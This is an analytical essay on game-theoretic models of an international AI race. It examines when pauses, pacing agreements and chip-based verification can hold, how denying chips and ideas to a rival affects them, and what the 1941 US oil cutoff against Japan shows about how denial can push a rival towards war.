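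Emery-Xu and colleagues consider races in which the loser's tests can also cause a disaster. Each state then controls only part of the danger and has less reason to be careful. If both states' tests matter equally, enmity is 0.9 and neither state knows its capability, the safety level can be 45 percent lower than when only the winner's tests matter. This version seems closer to the AI race, where companies in both countries run powerful systems at the same time.

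A wide gap does not always make the follower more cautious. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a follower waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, provided that it is not very capable or that the rivals are only moderately hostile. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work by Stafford in which a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Chip controls that widen the gap with a very hostile follower could therefore make it more willing to take risks.

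### When a pause serves each side's own interest

A common objection to any pause is that if one country does not build the technology, another will. As the forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out, this treats racing as the better choice whatever the rival does. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest alone can favour a pause if losing control of superintelligence is bad enough. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a team with maximum enmity loses no more from a disaster than from a rival's victory. The newer model lets a catastrophe be far worse than losing, even when the winner takes everything. Two states each choose to race or pause, and four variables determine what they do:

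- The capability gap, Δ, is the leader's advantage over the follower.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser benefits as much as the winner, to 1, where the winner takes everything.
- The cost of losing control, C, is measured against a safe win, which is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − W and a catastrophe is worth −C.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, determines how easily luck can overcome the gap. It works as the inverse of decisiveness, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to m = 10.

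A state that pauses takes full precautions, while one that races gains speed by accepting a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. If the two states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and σ is 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins 82 percent of the time.

If C is 3 and both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, which is worth 0.5. Breaking the pause is worth 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15 × 3), or about 0.33, so neither has a reason to cheat. But if the rival is already racing, pausing is worth −0.19 and racing −0.03, so both racing is also stable, and the game is again a stag hunt. If C were 1, breaking the pause would be worth 0.57, more than the 0.5 from keeping it, and the pause would collapse.

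Pausing alone does little good because the rival will probably win anyway. It lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 15 percent to about 12 percent. A state therefore needs a much greater fear of catastrophe to pause against a racer than to keep a joint pause. Let x be the chance of catastrophe from racing and q the rival's chance of winning when both sides pause. A state will keep a joint pause if

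C ≥ (W/x)(1 − exp[−x/σ])q − 1

and it will pause even against a racing rival if

C ≥ (W(1 − x)/x)(exp[x/σ] − 1)q − 1

These two thresholds, worked out for each side, produce four situations. Roussel and colleagues call them preemption (both race), trust (either joint outcome is stable), subversion (the leader pauses and the follower races) and safe harmony (both pause). With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a 15 percent risk, they occur at these values of C:

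| Leader's advantage | Both race | Trust game | Leader pauses, follower races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | never | above 8.9 |
| Δ = 0.1 | below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | never | above 4.3 |
| Δ = 0.2 | below 1.4 | never | 1.4 to 3.6 | above 3.6 |

A larger lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. If C is 2, equally matched states could sustain a pause, but with a gap of 0.1 they both race, and with a gap of 0.2 the follower races while the leader pauses. If C is 5, a larger lead promotes a pause, because the leader pauses whatever the follower does and the follower does best by pausing too. In this model, denial promotes a pause only if the follower is already very afraid of losing control.

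Roussel and colleagues take the 15 percent figure from surveys in which between 38 and 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of a disastrous outcome. Those estimates concern the arrival of advanced AI as a whole and do not isolate the danger that racing adds. In the model, the figure also determines how much speed a racer gains. At a 5 percent risk, a racer beats an equally capable pausing rival only 62 percent of the time. C then has to reach 2.9 to sustain a joint pause, up from 1.6 at 15 percent, but pausing against a racer requires only 5.2, down from 8.9.

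The case for a pause is much weaker if a country can gain a lot of speed at little extra risk. If a 5 percent risk gave as much speed as the 15 percent risk does, a joint pause would require C to be at least 6.8, and pausing while the rival races would require a C of about 32.

The other two variables, W and σ, also change the thresholds. Lowering W from 1 to 0.7 halves the threshold for a joint pause between equals, from 1.6 to 0.8. Doubling σ also roughly halves that threshold, and it cuts the threshold for pausing against a racer from 8.9 to 2.2. In the model, σ measures uncertainty about who will win. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their equations.

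When both states pause in the model, one of them still reaches superintelligence, safely, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 keeps an 88 percent chance of being that state. Such a leader would accept the pause at any value of C. If the agreement instead erased the lead and left each side with a 50 percent chance, the leader would break it unless C was above about 2.2. A leader would therefore accept a slower, safer race more readily than a freeze that lets the follower catch up.

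Both governments also have to be worried enough. If two equally capable states have C at 5 and C at 1, the less worried state races whatever happens, and the more worried one does better by racing too. Roussel and colleagues leave such differences to later work. As evidence that concern is rising, they cite the more than 30,000 signatures on a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause and the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year. This is weak evidence that either Washington or Beijing has passed the threshold, because a government gives up very little by signing a declaration. Roussel and colleagues accept that there currently seems to be little room for a moratorium.

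### Pacing against a moving safety threshold

A government or company can adjust how fast it develops AI over time, rather than commit permanently to racing or stopping. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing AI development so that safety research and institutions can catch up. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without government intervention.

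Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and preparedness, advances at a fixed speed g of less than 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can occur at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits. The risk may grow as capability gets further ahead of safety.

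Each firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's rises. The effect of its own capability is stronger, so both firms profit when they advance together. Let r be the rate at which firms discount the future, and suppose that the disaster rate above the threshold is a constant λ. For two firms level with each other and with the threshold, the two courses are worth

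pacing: 1 / (r − g(α − β))

racing: 1 / (r + λ − (α − β))

Pacing is worth more when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β)

If the disaster rate is below the extra profit growth that both firms get from racing, either firm would abandon a joint slowdown, so the slowdown cannot be permanent.

Racing can remain stable after the risk passes that level. A firm facing a rival that always races gives up its own advantage if it slows, so it weighs the risk against a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. Between the two cutoffs, both racing and pacing are stable. Above the upper cutoff, pacing remains stable but racing does not, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

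In one numerical example, α is 2, β is 1, r is 3 and g is 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. At a disaster rate of 0.9, each firm gets 0.40 if both pace from the threshold and 0.345 if both race, so both would prefer to pace. But a firm with a small lead gets only 0.340 if it slows and its rival never does, so neither wants to slow down alone.

If time is in years, a disaster rate of 0.5 means a 39 percent chance of disaster within a year. The cutoffs are this high because profits in the example grow extremely fast. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, the cutoffs fall to 0.05 and 0.1, so an annual risk of about 5 percent would be enough to make pacing possible. Faster safety research lowers both cutoffs because pacing then gives up less growth. When risk increases with distance from the threshold, more patient firms also have more reason to pace, since they give more weight to the dangers later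 in the race.

Under this form of pacing, the leader loses its lead. It waits or moves at the speed of safety research while the follower races until it catches up, and then both pace together. A government that wants a permanent lead would find that unacceptable. Systems already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause, so the leader does better by racing on if safety research has fallen too far behind. An offer to pace is therefore more likely to work before the gap between capability and safety becomes large.

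Hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that rivals see a new system only when its developer deploys it, after a lag L. A firm that secretly races during the lag gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can react. In the same example, with a constant disaster rate of 0.9 above the threshold, pacing can be sustained if the lag is no longer than about 0.6 years. At a rate of 0.7, the limit is about 0.2 years, or ten weeks. At rates above the upper cutoff, pacing can be sustained with a lag of any length.

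One remedy is an independent evaluator inside each company who reports on systems before deployment. Armstrong and colleagues found that information can be dangerous, but in the earlier models each team sets its safety level once and cannot react to its rivals, so learning that a rival is close only increases the temptation to cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that sees its rival speed up can speed up too, and expecting that response discourages cheating. Inspection is therefore more useful within an agreement that both sides can abandon quickly than in a race where they have already made their choices.

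Fudenberg and Koh study firms and say only that they think the results "might also apply" to competition between the United States and China. States should find pacing easier in one respect, because a firm in the model loses only its profits in a disaster, while a government would lose far more. Fudenberg and Koh note that counting wider losses favours pacing. But in the model neither firm can win a final victory that eliminates the other, and governments worry most that superintelligence would give a rival such a victory.

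A government might also care mainly about its position relative to its rival. In the model, β is then almost as large as α, so advancing together brings almost no benefit. The lower cutoff falls towards zero, while the upper one stays the same. Pacing becomes possible at very low levels of risk, but so does a race that both sides would rather avoid. The outcome therefore depends more on trust when rivalry is this intense.

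### Who bears the catastrophe and what winning is worth

The most serious challenge to the claim that fear of catastrophe can restrain a race comes from Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two states are close to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do all human cognitive tasks. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and brings a prize V, of which the second state receives a share S. Otherwise both states suffer a loss D. Going first is worth

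(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and going second is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both expressions and cancels out, so a state does better by going first whenever (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I, however large D is. Suppose the prize is 100, the winner keeps all of it, the chance of safety is one half, the cost is 10 and the catastrophe is 1,000. Going first is worth −460 and going second is worth −500. If the catastrophe were ten times worse, going first would still be better by 40.

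The algebra is right, but it assumes that if one state waits, the other deploys an equally dangerous system, so waiting prevents nothing. The trust game of Roussel and colleagues has a milder version of this problem, because pausing against a rival that races barely reduces the danger. If one state's restraint leads the other to wait as well, the choice is no longer between going first and going second, and the size of the catastrophe matters again.

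Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse the choice between racing and cooperating before a race has begun. As Tan summarises their result, cooperation becomes stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the first mover's advantage. Tan replies that the race is already under way and that a rival's acceleration is now the default. Katzke and Futerman see a trust dilemma and think a rival could still choose restraint. The disagreement is largely about how Beijing or Washington would respond to an offer of restraint, which cannot be determined from a payoff formula.

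The assumption that everyone suffers equally also matters. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a race game in which unsafe development can cause a setback only for the winner. Staying behind is then a form of protection, and a larger setback is a reason to be careful. Tan draws a similar contrast with nuclear deterrence, where a state that does not strike first can expect to survive. The models differ on these points as follows:

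| Model | Whom a catastrophe harms | Catastrophe compared with losing | What winning is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues; Emery-Xu and colleagues | Everyone equally | As bad or worse, depending on enmity | A one-time prize; the loser may share the benefits |
| Roussel and colleagues | Both states equally | Can be far worse | A one-time prize; the loser may share the benefits |
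| Fudenberg and Koh | Both firms | Ends all future profit | Higher profits while the lead lasts |
| Tan | Both states equally | Can be far worse | Nearly everything, unless the winner shares |
| *Humans Are More Diverse* | The winner only | Falls only on the winner | A prize, less the risk of a setback |

Beliefs about who is safer can turn fear of catastrophe into a reason to race. Suppose a government thinks its own system has a 60 percent chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50 percent chance. In Tan's model, this difference adds a tenth of D, the loss from a catastrophe, to the value of going first. If D is 1,000, the added value is 100, as much as the whole prize. A government that takes the danger seriously but considers its rival careless may therefore be the most eager to win. Evidence that both countries' safety practices are equally good would weaken this motive.

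Making defeat less harmful still encourages restraint under most of these changes. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, less enmity makes the leader more careful, and in Roussel and colleagues' model, a smaller advantage for the winner makes a pause easier. In Tan's model, the incentive to go first disappears if the two states split the prize equally. A credible promise to share the benefits of AI would therefore support restraint under very different assumptions about catastrophe. Denying inputs to the follower could have the opposite effect if it convinces the follower that the leader will exclude it from those benefits after winning.

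Tan also proposes that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if their system lacks a safety certificate. Fully correcting their incentives would require a deposit of twice the cost of the catastrophe, which Tan accepts nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still deter some unsafe deployment. However, no authority exists to collect deposits from rival powers.

Two-player models also leave out competition within each country. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Two governments might both prefer a pause while the companies within each country still have reason to race one another,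 so a pause between states would also require each government to restrain its own industry.

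## Models in which denial and restraint affect each other

Most models of AI races take the gap between leader and follower as given, but input denial is meant to widen it. A wider gap changes how quickly the follower could cheat on a pause, and may also change how much the follower gains by honoring one. Gan models a pause between two AI powers in enough detail to show both effects, but not how they combine.

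### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan's follower advances through its own research and through diffusion. In the simplest version, own research adds a constant amount, a, every month. Diffusion closes a fixed share, d, of the remaining gap, so it slows as the follower gets closer and has less left to copy. If the leader stops when the gap is G, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + u) / d

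months, where u = dG/a is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader stops.

Gan assumes that the follower starts six months behind and would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose Plan A scenario includes a five-year pause. The formula matches them when d is about 13 percent a month and u is about 3.9, so diffusion supplies 80 percent of the follower's progress at first. At its initial speed, the follower would close the gap in six months. Catching up takes 12 months instead because diffusion fades, leaving the follower to rely on its own, slower research. The 80 percent is derived from the two assumed times, not measured, and would be 58 percent if the follower started eight months behind.

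A fuller simulation adds growing compute and research that speeds up as models improve. The chance of a catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race, but 29 percent if the leader alone pauses for 12 months, the longest it can wait without losing its lead, and spends the time on safety research. But a rule that caps the leader's monthly risk while the follower races raises the chance to 97 percent, because it slows the leader late in the race, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

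A 12-month pause by both countries leaves the risk at 27 percent, barely lower than if the leader pauses alone. But a mutual pause can last longer, and a 24-month pause lowers the risk to 7 percent. These figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends for everyone once either country has AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the slower country's programme remains dangerous after that, the risk with a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

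### Why the agreement runs out of time

Each country in the model can keep the pause or attempt a breakout, which is a secret advance. The leader's payoff comes first in this table:

| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

In Gan's model, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. Survival is worth 1 to each country. Full strategic control is worth another 4, and each country expects half of that unless one breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Advancing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. Cooperation is therefore worth 2.5 to each country (0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2), and a race is worth 1.0 (0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8). Gan chose these values as an illustration and says there is no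 evidence to guide the figures for survival and control.

The response window, w, is the time a country has to detect a breakout and answer it before the advantage is lost. If monitoring would turn up m findings a month on average, it catches a breakout in time with probability 1 − exp(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and both get the race payoff. Keeping the pause pays at least as well as cheating if

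m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Monitoring also has to be affordable. Gan sets its cost to each country at 27m, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by cooperating instead of racing:

m ≤ 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556

Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, so the leader has 12 months to answer a breakout. Compared with keeping the pause, getting caught would leave the follower 1.5 worse off, while succeeding would leave it only 0.7 better off. A 32 percent chance of catching a breakout in time is therefore enough to deter one. At that rate, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

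The pause stops research on more capable AI systems but does not stop either country from installing chips, and compute in the model doubles every six months. A later breakout therefore starts from the same capability but with more compute, so the follower catches up with the leader sooner.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of cooperating after monitoring costs |
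|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

At month 18.9 the window falls below 6.89 months. Monitoring closely enough to deter a breakout would then cost more than the agreement is worth, and both countries would rather race. In Powell's theory of shifting power, the danger comes from a change in the balance between states. In this model the visible gap in capability never changes, so a government that watched only the gap would miss the problem.

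Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, close to the end of the planned 36-month pause, and doubling the cost prevents it from starting. A two-month delay in restarting the leader's programme ends the agreement earlier, at month 10.9. If the agreement also commits the follower to match the leader's safety research, and inspectors can confirm that it does, cooperation becomes more valuable and lasts until month 25.5.

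Faster growth in compute shortens the agreement, which ends at month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months. Gan takes this growth as given, but the equations imply that the window would stop shrinking if both countries also froze their stocks of chips. A pause on training that still allows chip purchases is therefore less durable than one that also freezes chip stocks.

Month 18.9 depends on two assumptions and is not a forecast. First, the model assumes that a country loses something important as soon as its rival overtakes it, even briefly. In the simulation, a follower that cheats on the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes first. If only finishing first matters, the follower has no reason to cheat. Second, the payoffs reflect milder risks than the simulation produces. With the simulation's risks, a race is so dangerous at first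 that the leader would rather let the follower cheat than restart. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can hold only from then until month 10.4.

### How denial lengthens the response window

In Gan's full simulation, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter to represent chip controls lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion to represent better protection of the leader's ideas lengthens it to 14.9 months. The simple formula gives longer times, 13.8 and 16.3 months, because it ignores how the follower's research accelerates during catch-up.

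The comparison does not show that protecting ideas works better than restricting chips, because it sets a 50 percent cut to one against a 25 percent cut to the other. A 10 percent cut to either would add about 0.6 months. Gan also leaves out each policy's cost and feasibility.

Either policy gives the leader more time to pause alone. Cutting the follower's own research by a quarter lets the leader wait 13.5 months and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 29 to 24 percent. Halving diffusion lets the leader wait 15.2 months and lowers the chance to 18 percent.

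A wider gap helps a mutual pause for the same reason, and near-equal rivals need more monitoring. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Neither side would pay for that much at Gan's baseline cost, but at half that cost an agreement could at least begin.

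A lead in compute can make up for a shorter lead in capability. When the follower learns nothing from the leader and has equal compute, a pause can start only if the leader is at least 11.6 months ahead. The required lead falls to 7.3 months if the follower has half the leader's compute and to 4.9 months if it has a quarter.

If the two countries are also equal in capability, a breakout immediately puts the country that cheats ahead, so an agreement can work only if a small lead is harmless. If a breakout becomes decisive after six months of full-speed progress, no agreement is possible at the baseline cost. If it takes 12 months, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. An agreement between the original, unequal rivals also lasts until month 12.4 if a secret advance by the leader becomes decisive after 12 months of full-speed progress, because the other country then has less time to respond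 to the leader's breakout.

### How denial may weaken the follower's interest in a deal

The baseline payoffs assume that an open race would give each country half of the strategic control at stake, and that a pause preserves those shares. Denial may increase the leader's share. If it rises to 55 percent, the follower's payoff from cooperation falls from 2.5 to 2.32, and its payoff from a race falls from 1.0 to 0.88. A successful breakout is still worth 3.2.

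The follower would now gain more from a breakout and less from cooperation. The shortest response window that can sustain the agreement rises from 6.89 to 8.94 months, and the agreement ends at month 10.8 instead of 18.9. If the leader's share is 60 percent, the agreement ends at month 2.9.

Gan reports the longer catch-up time and the tilted race separately, and notes that a wider lead that also tilted the race would have opposing effects. Combining the two results is an inference that goes beyond the paper and relies on assumed, not estimated, payoffs, but the equations allow a rough calculation. Research capacity doubles every year in the model, so cutting the follower's research speed by a quarter is equivalent to setting its compute back about five months. If the payoffs stayed the same, the agreement would last about five months longer, until month 24. If the policy also raised the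 leader's share to 55 percent, the agreement would end around month 16, sooner than with no denial.

The two effects cancel when the leader's share is about 53 percent. With these numbers, denial prolongs the agreement only if it shifts the expected outcome of a race by less than three percentage points, which is a small change for a policy meant to help the leader win. Different payoffs would change that threshold. The leader could also offset the shift by promising the follower more. If the follower expects 55 percent of control and the leader 45 percent, the agreement lasts until month 25.7.

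Denial can also fail to widen the gap. A follower that loses access to the leader's ideas may invest more in its own research, which does not fade as the gap closes. In Gan's comparisons, if diffusion's share of the follower's early progress falls from 81 to 41 percent and its own research makes up the difference, the follower is still six months behind and moving at the same initial speed. But it could catch a paused leader in 7.6 months, and the agreement would end at month 2.5.

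*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises a model of export controls by Yoon and colleagues that produces a similar reaction. In the model, very strict controls speed up the rival's domestic innovation, while lax ones allow persistent evasion. The most effective controls are enforced strictly enough to prevent evasion without imposing unmanageable costs on the firms that must comply.

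### Faster detection and the chance of winning by cheating

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, study agreements that rely on a proposed kind of AI chip. A second processor inside a tamper-resistant casing would report what the chip has been doing, or stop it from breaking agreed rules. Their model of compliance gives each side a value of 1 for continued cooperation and 0 for either losing a race or suffering a catastrophe. Let V be the value of winning, P the chance that a race ends in catastrophe, and W the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. Keeping the agreement is better than breaking it if

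V(1 − P)W < 1

With V at 1.5 and P at 10 percent, the agreement holds only if W is below 0.74. Fast detection keeps W near one half, because the other side resumes development before the defector has built much of a lead. Breaking the agreement is then worth only about 0.68. If detection is slow and W reaches 0.9, breaking the agreement is worth 1.22 and the agreement fails. When P is above one third, breaking the agreement is never worthwhile at this value of V, however slow detection is.

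The result depends heavily on how much each side wants to win. If V is 2, W has to stay below 0.56, which leaves little room for delay. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably rather lose to a human rival than suffer a catastrophe that destroyed both countries. Accounting for that preference makes cheating more attractive. The model also assumes that faster detection lowers W but doesn't calculate by how much. Gan's response window supplies that link.

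The same inequality applies to the decision to join. If denial gives the leader an 80 percent chance of winning an open race, racing is worth 1.08 to it, and it would refuse an equal agreement unless the chance of catastrophe were above about 17 percent or the follower made concessions. Both sides could still gain from a deal, since cooperation is worth a total of 2 to them and racing is worth only 1.35.

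Denial makes the leader reluctant to cooperate in Aarne and Petrie's model but the follower reluctant in Gan's, because the models assume different terms. Aarne and Petrie assume an equal agreement, which gives a strong leader little reason to sign. Gan assumes that a pause preserves the leader's larger share, which gives the follower more reason to cheat. A leader that has used denial to pull ahead will probably want terms that reflect its lead, but the follower has the most reason to break such terms.

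If chips only report violations, both countries can immediately put them to forbidden uses, so one violation could start a very fast race. Chips that block violations prevent this as long as the locks work. But a country that secretly learned to break the locks could gain a larger lead, because its rival's chips would still be locked. Stronger enforcement could therefore raise W when it fails.

### Tracking chips for export controls and for treaties

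A government enforcing an export ban needs to know whether the chips it allowed abroad have stayed with the approved buyer. Inspectors verifying a pause need to know whether the chips a country declared are still at the monitored sites, and whether the country has any it didn't declare. Ansari rates location checks and chip registries as useful for both purposes.

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a coded message from a server at a known place. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a quick answer proves that the chip is nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. A registry records each chip's owner and history. Inspectors can then visit a random sample, as Aarne and Petrie propose, to look for missing chips or signs of tampering.

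Tracking chips under export controls could also make a later treaty easier to verify. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) distinguishes keeping new chips inside a monitored system from finding chips that are already hidden, which is much harder. Export controls and production tracking both help with new chips, and if they work, inspectors have to search only for chips that went missing before the agreement began.

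That search could be difficult. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data linking 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think much of the rest is traceable too, but that about a million chips could remain unaccounted for. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, because it needs large, distinctive cooling equipment. A site with a tenth of that computing power can use the same cooling units as a hospital or supermarket. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a site equivalent to 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if a government is actively hiding it.

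Hidden chips would leave less time to respond to a breakout, because the side breaking out could use computing power that the other side had not counted. They could also be used to automate forbidden research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says this would usually require both unmonitored chips and the weights of a capable model, and it considers controls on the spread of chips important for verifying an agreement. But a ban also gives buyers a reason to smuggle and hide chips. Denial therefore makes verification easier only if tracking keeps more chips visible than the ban leads buyers to hide.

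Under export controls, the exporter tracks its rival's chips and keeps the data. A treaty has to cover the exporter's chips as well, and both sides have to see the results and trust the equipment. Aarne and Petrie suggest fitting each device with two security processors, one from each bloc, and locking the device if the processors' outputs differ. Neither bloc would then have to trust the other's processor, although both would still have to trust the casing around the processors.

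Knowing where a chip is does not reveal what it is computing, and Ansari finds that tools for checking use, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's calculations, are much less mature than tools for checking location. They could take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely. They also depend on a few firms continuing to make nearly all advanced chips, since a country with its own supply could leave the meters out. Ansari expects that concentration to erode by sometime between about 2032 and 2036. If strict controls speed up the follower's chip industry, as in the model by Yoon and colleagues, they would leave less time to build the equipment a treaty needs.

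An agreement could deny chips to countries that don't join. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would restrict the most advanced chips to participating states. A follower would then know what it had to do to get them. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe a similar arrangement in which members share a list of controlled countries and an international authority issues the licences. They warn that such an agreement would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break it. A country could join, stock up on chips and leave. Aarne and Petrie's design could include operating licences that expire, so the chips would stop working unless someone renewed their licences. The follower would then have to accept hardware that others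 could switch off, and Ansari expects many states to refuse if a single government holds that power.

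## Historical cases of withholding technology from a rival

In the models, the follower's response to denial depends on payoffs the modeller chooses. Historical cases show how governments actually responded. Japan went to war in 1941 after other countries cut off its oil. The Soviet Union spied, smuggled and copied to get the computer technology it was denied. Britain and China built their own bombs when others withheld nuclear know-how, while most countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty have gone without one.

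### The oil cutoff against Japan

In 1941 Japan imported about 90 percent of its oil, and at least three-quarters of those imports came from the United States. The only other convenient source that could meet Japan's needs was the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia (Record 2009, *Japan's Decision for War in 1941*). Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the war made it more dependent on American oil while turning American opinion against supplying that oil.

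The United States restricted trade with Japan in stages. It ended the two countries' commercial treaty in January 1940, stopped sales of aviation fuel and some scrap metal that July, and by early 1941 had extended the ban to all scrap iron, steel and copper. Japan's steel industry had to run well below capacity, but the army stayed in China. In July 1941 Japanese troops moved into southern French Indochina, within reach of British Malaya and the Dutch East Indies. President Roosevelt responded on 26 July by freezing Japanese assets in the United States, so Japan needed US government permission to spend its dollars on oil. Britain and the Netherlands took similar steps.

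Roosevelt did not plan a complete cutoff. He described the freeze as a noose that he would jerk "now and then", and believed that stopping all oil would drive Japan to attack the Indies. But officials led by Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, refused every application, and Japan lost between half and three-quarters of its foreign trade. Roosevelt found out after meeting Churchill in August and let the cutoff stand.

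Miller, in *Bankrupting the Enemy*, also holds Acheson responsible for turning a temporary measure into something much harsher. Lehmann (2009), in *Keeping Friends Close and Enemies Closer*, argues instead that the embargo was deliberate and grew out of a policy dating from the 1920s, when the United States became Japan's main oil supplier partly to keep Japan from realigning with Britain. If Miller is right, licensing officials can make a control far more severe than their leader intended, and the target cannot know that they did.

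Japan had prepared for such a cutoff. After the League of Nations sanctioned Italy for invading Ethiopia in 1935, Tokyo sent a secret mission there to study how the Italians had coped, according to a CIA review of Nicholas Mulder's history of sanctions. Even so, Japan's oil stocks in 1941 would last only 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less in a major war. The head of the Planning Board warned in September that the stocks would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. The navy's chief of staff, Admiral Nagano, thought the fleet could fight for a year and a half.

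The naval balance was also about to turn against Japan. Its fleet had 70 percent of the American fleet's total tonnage in late 1941, and Japanese planners expected the figure to fall to 65 percent in 1942, 50 percent in 1943 and 30 percent in 1944. The expected decline came from a shipbuilding programme that Congress had approved in 1940, a year before the oil cutoff. Japan was therefore already the declining state in the inequality on shifting power, and losing its oil gave it a second reason to fight early.

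#### How the cutoff led to war

The freeze surprised Japanese leaders (Morton, *Japan's Decision for War*). Nagano first advised dropping the alliance with Germany and Italy and reaching an agreement with the United States. The army disagreed, and on 6 September a conference before the Emperor adopted a compromise. Talks would continue, but if they showed no prospect of success by early October, Japan would "forthwith decide upon war" (University of Virginia Law Library, *Decision Following the Imperial Conference of September 6, 1941*). The prime minister, Prince Konoye, apparently did not read this as a decision for war, but the war minister, General Tojo, did. Konoye resigned in October after Tojo refused to withdraw troops from China, and Tojo replaced him.

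Japan could have limited its attack to the British and Dutch colonies, which had the oil and other materials it wanted. But its navy insisted that the United States would join the war anyway, and that American forces in the Philippines could cut the sea route to Japan. Japan raided Pearl Harbor to protect its conquest of Southeast Asia. Acheson had assumed that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Many Japanese leaders agreed that they would probably lose a long war but considered the alternative worse.

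Japan's leaders knew what would end the cutoff. On 20 November 1941 Japan offered to leave southern Indochina at once in return for oil, restored trade and American non-interference in its settlement with China. American officials drafted a temporary deal, which the US army and navy wanted because it would give them time to prepare, but China protested bitterly, with Churchill's support. On 26 November Secretary of State Cordell Hull presented different terms. Under the *Hull Note* (World and Japan Database, 1941), both governments would lift their freezes and negotiate a trade agreement, and Japan would withdraw all its forces from China and Indochina.

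Japan's occupation of southern Indochina had triggered the freeze, but to end the freeze Japan now also had to give up four years of conquest in China. Record thinks no Japanese leader could have accepted this. Japanese officials also feared that the Americans would demand Manchuria and Korea next. The fleet that would attack Pearl Harbor left port on the day of Hull's note, although Japan's plans allowed for calling off the attack if the talks succeeded.

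The cutoff deprived Japan of foreign oil for less than eight months, because Japanese forces had captured the Dutch East Indies by March 1942.

#### Whether war was coming anyway

Record believes that war was probably inevitable by the end of 1941 because Japan's ambitions were so extensive. On 2 July, more than three weeks before the freeze, Japanese leaders had resolved to advance south even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Admiral Yamamoto had ordered work on the Pearl Harbor plan in January. But navies plan for many wars that never happen, and Nagano and Konoye were still seeking a settlement after the freeze. Most plausibly, Japan had already accepted a risk of war, and the cutoff gave it a deadline.

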